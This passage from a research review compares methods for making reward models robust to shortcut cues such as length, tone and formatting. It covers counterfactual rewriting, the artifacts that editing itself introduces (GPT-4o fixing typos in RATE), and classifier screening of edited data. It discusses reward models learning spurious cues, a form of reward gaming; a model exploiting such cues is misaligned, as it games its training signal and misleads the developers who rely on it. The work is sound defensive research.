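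| Rewritten responses (Crome) | Nothing, but a model must list what makes an answer good | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Shortcut penalty (PRISM) | What it is and how to measure it | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| Prompt decoder | That it doesn't depend on the prompt | 83.1% | 85.4% |

The rows use different models and training data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Results for individual categories are even less stable. In Liu and colleagues' test, borrowed responses lowered accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6% and raised it on safety. When Lu and colleagues adapted the method to their setting, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 91.4% on reasoning and fell from 89.7% to 81.0% on safety. RewardBench's maths questions also contain the formatting cue described earlier, so a reward model that stops using the cue could score lower on those questions.

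None of the four methods keeps both responses fixed while changing the evidence to reverse the preference. Mao and colleagues' reversed pairs came closer, but they changed an instruction in the prompt rather than the evidence. The gains from these methods therefore provide information about length, tone and relevance, but little about whether a reward model checks an answer against a document.

### Artifacts from the editing itself

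Editing can also introduce new cues. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response and nothing else, so that they could measure how that attribute affects reward. GPT-4o regularly corrected typos as well.

In one test, typing mistakes were added to film reviews that began with a vowel, and GPT-4o then rewrote each review to begin with a consonant. The first letter shouldn't affect the reward. One such review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

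The solution was to have GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time, back to a vowel. This version also scored −5.6, and comparing the two rewritten versions gave the correct effect of zero. The correction works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward separately from the attribute under study. On public reward models, it gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of long and short responses. Some of the evidence for length bias in reward models may therefore come from other differences between long and short texts.

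Reber and colleagues designed the method for measurement, but the problem also matters for training. If the rewritten response is always the worse one, a reward model can learn to recognise rewritten text. Crome reduces this risk by using rewrites that improve responses as well as ones that damage them. Marks left by all rewriting then appear in both preferred and rejected responses, though a mark left only by damaging rewrites would still reveal which response is worse. This is a realistic concern, because the language models that Proebsting and Poliak used to write inference examples left far more artifacts than human writers did.

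Ye and colleagues screened their plots for the same problem. They trained four simple classifiers to tell the twins apart, using features such as file size and image statistics, and required all four to stay close to chance. The plots they had used to track learning failed at two of three densities, each time narrowly and in one of three repetitions. The new 20-point plots used for the main result passed. Developers could screen edited preference data similarly by training a classifier to pick out the edited response from the responses alone. A pass would show only that this particular classifier could not tell them apart.
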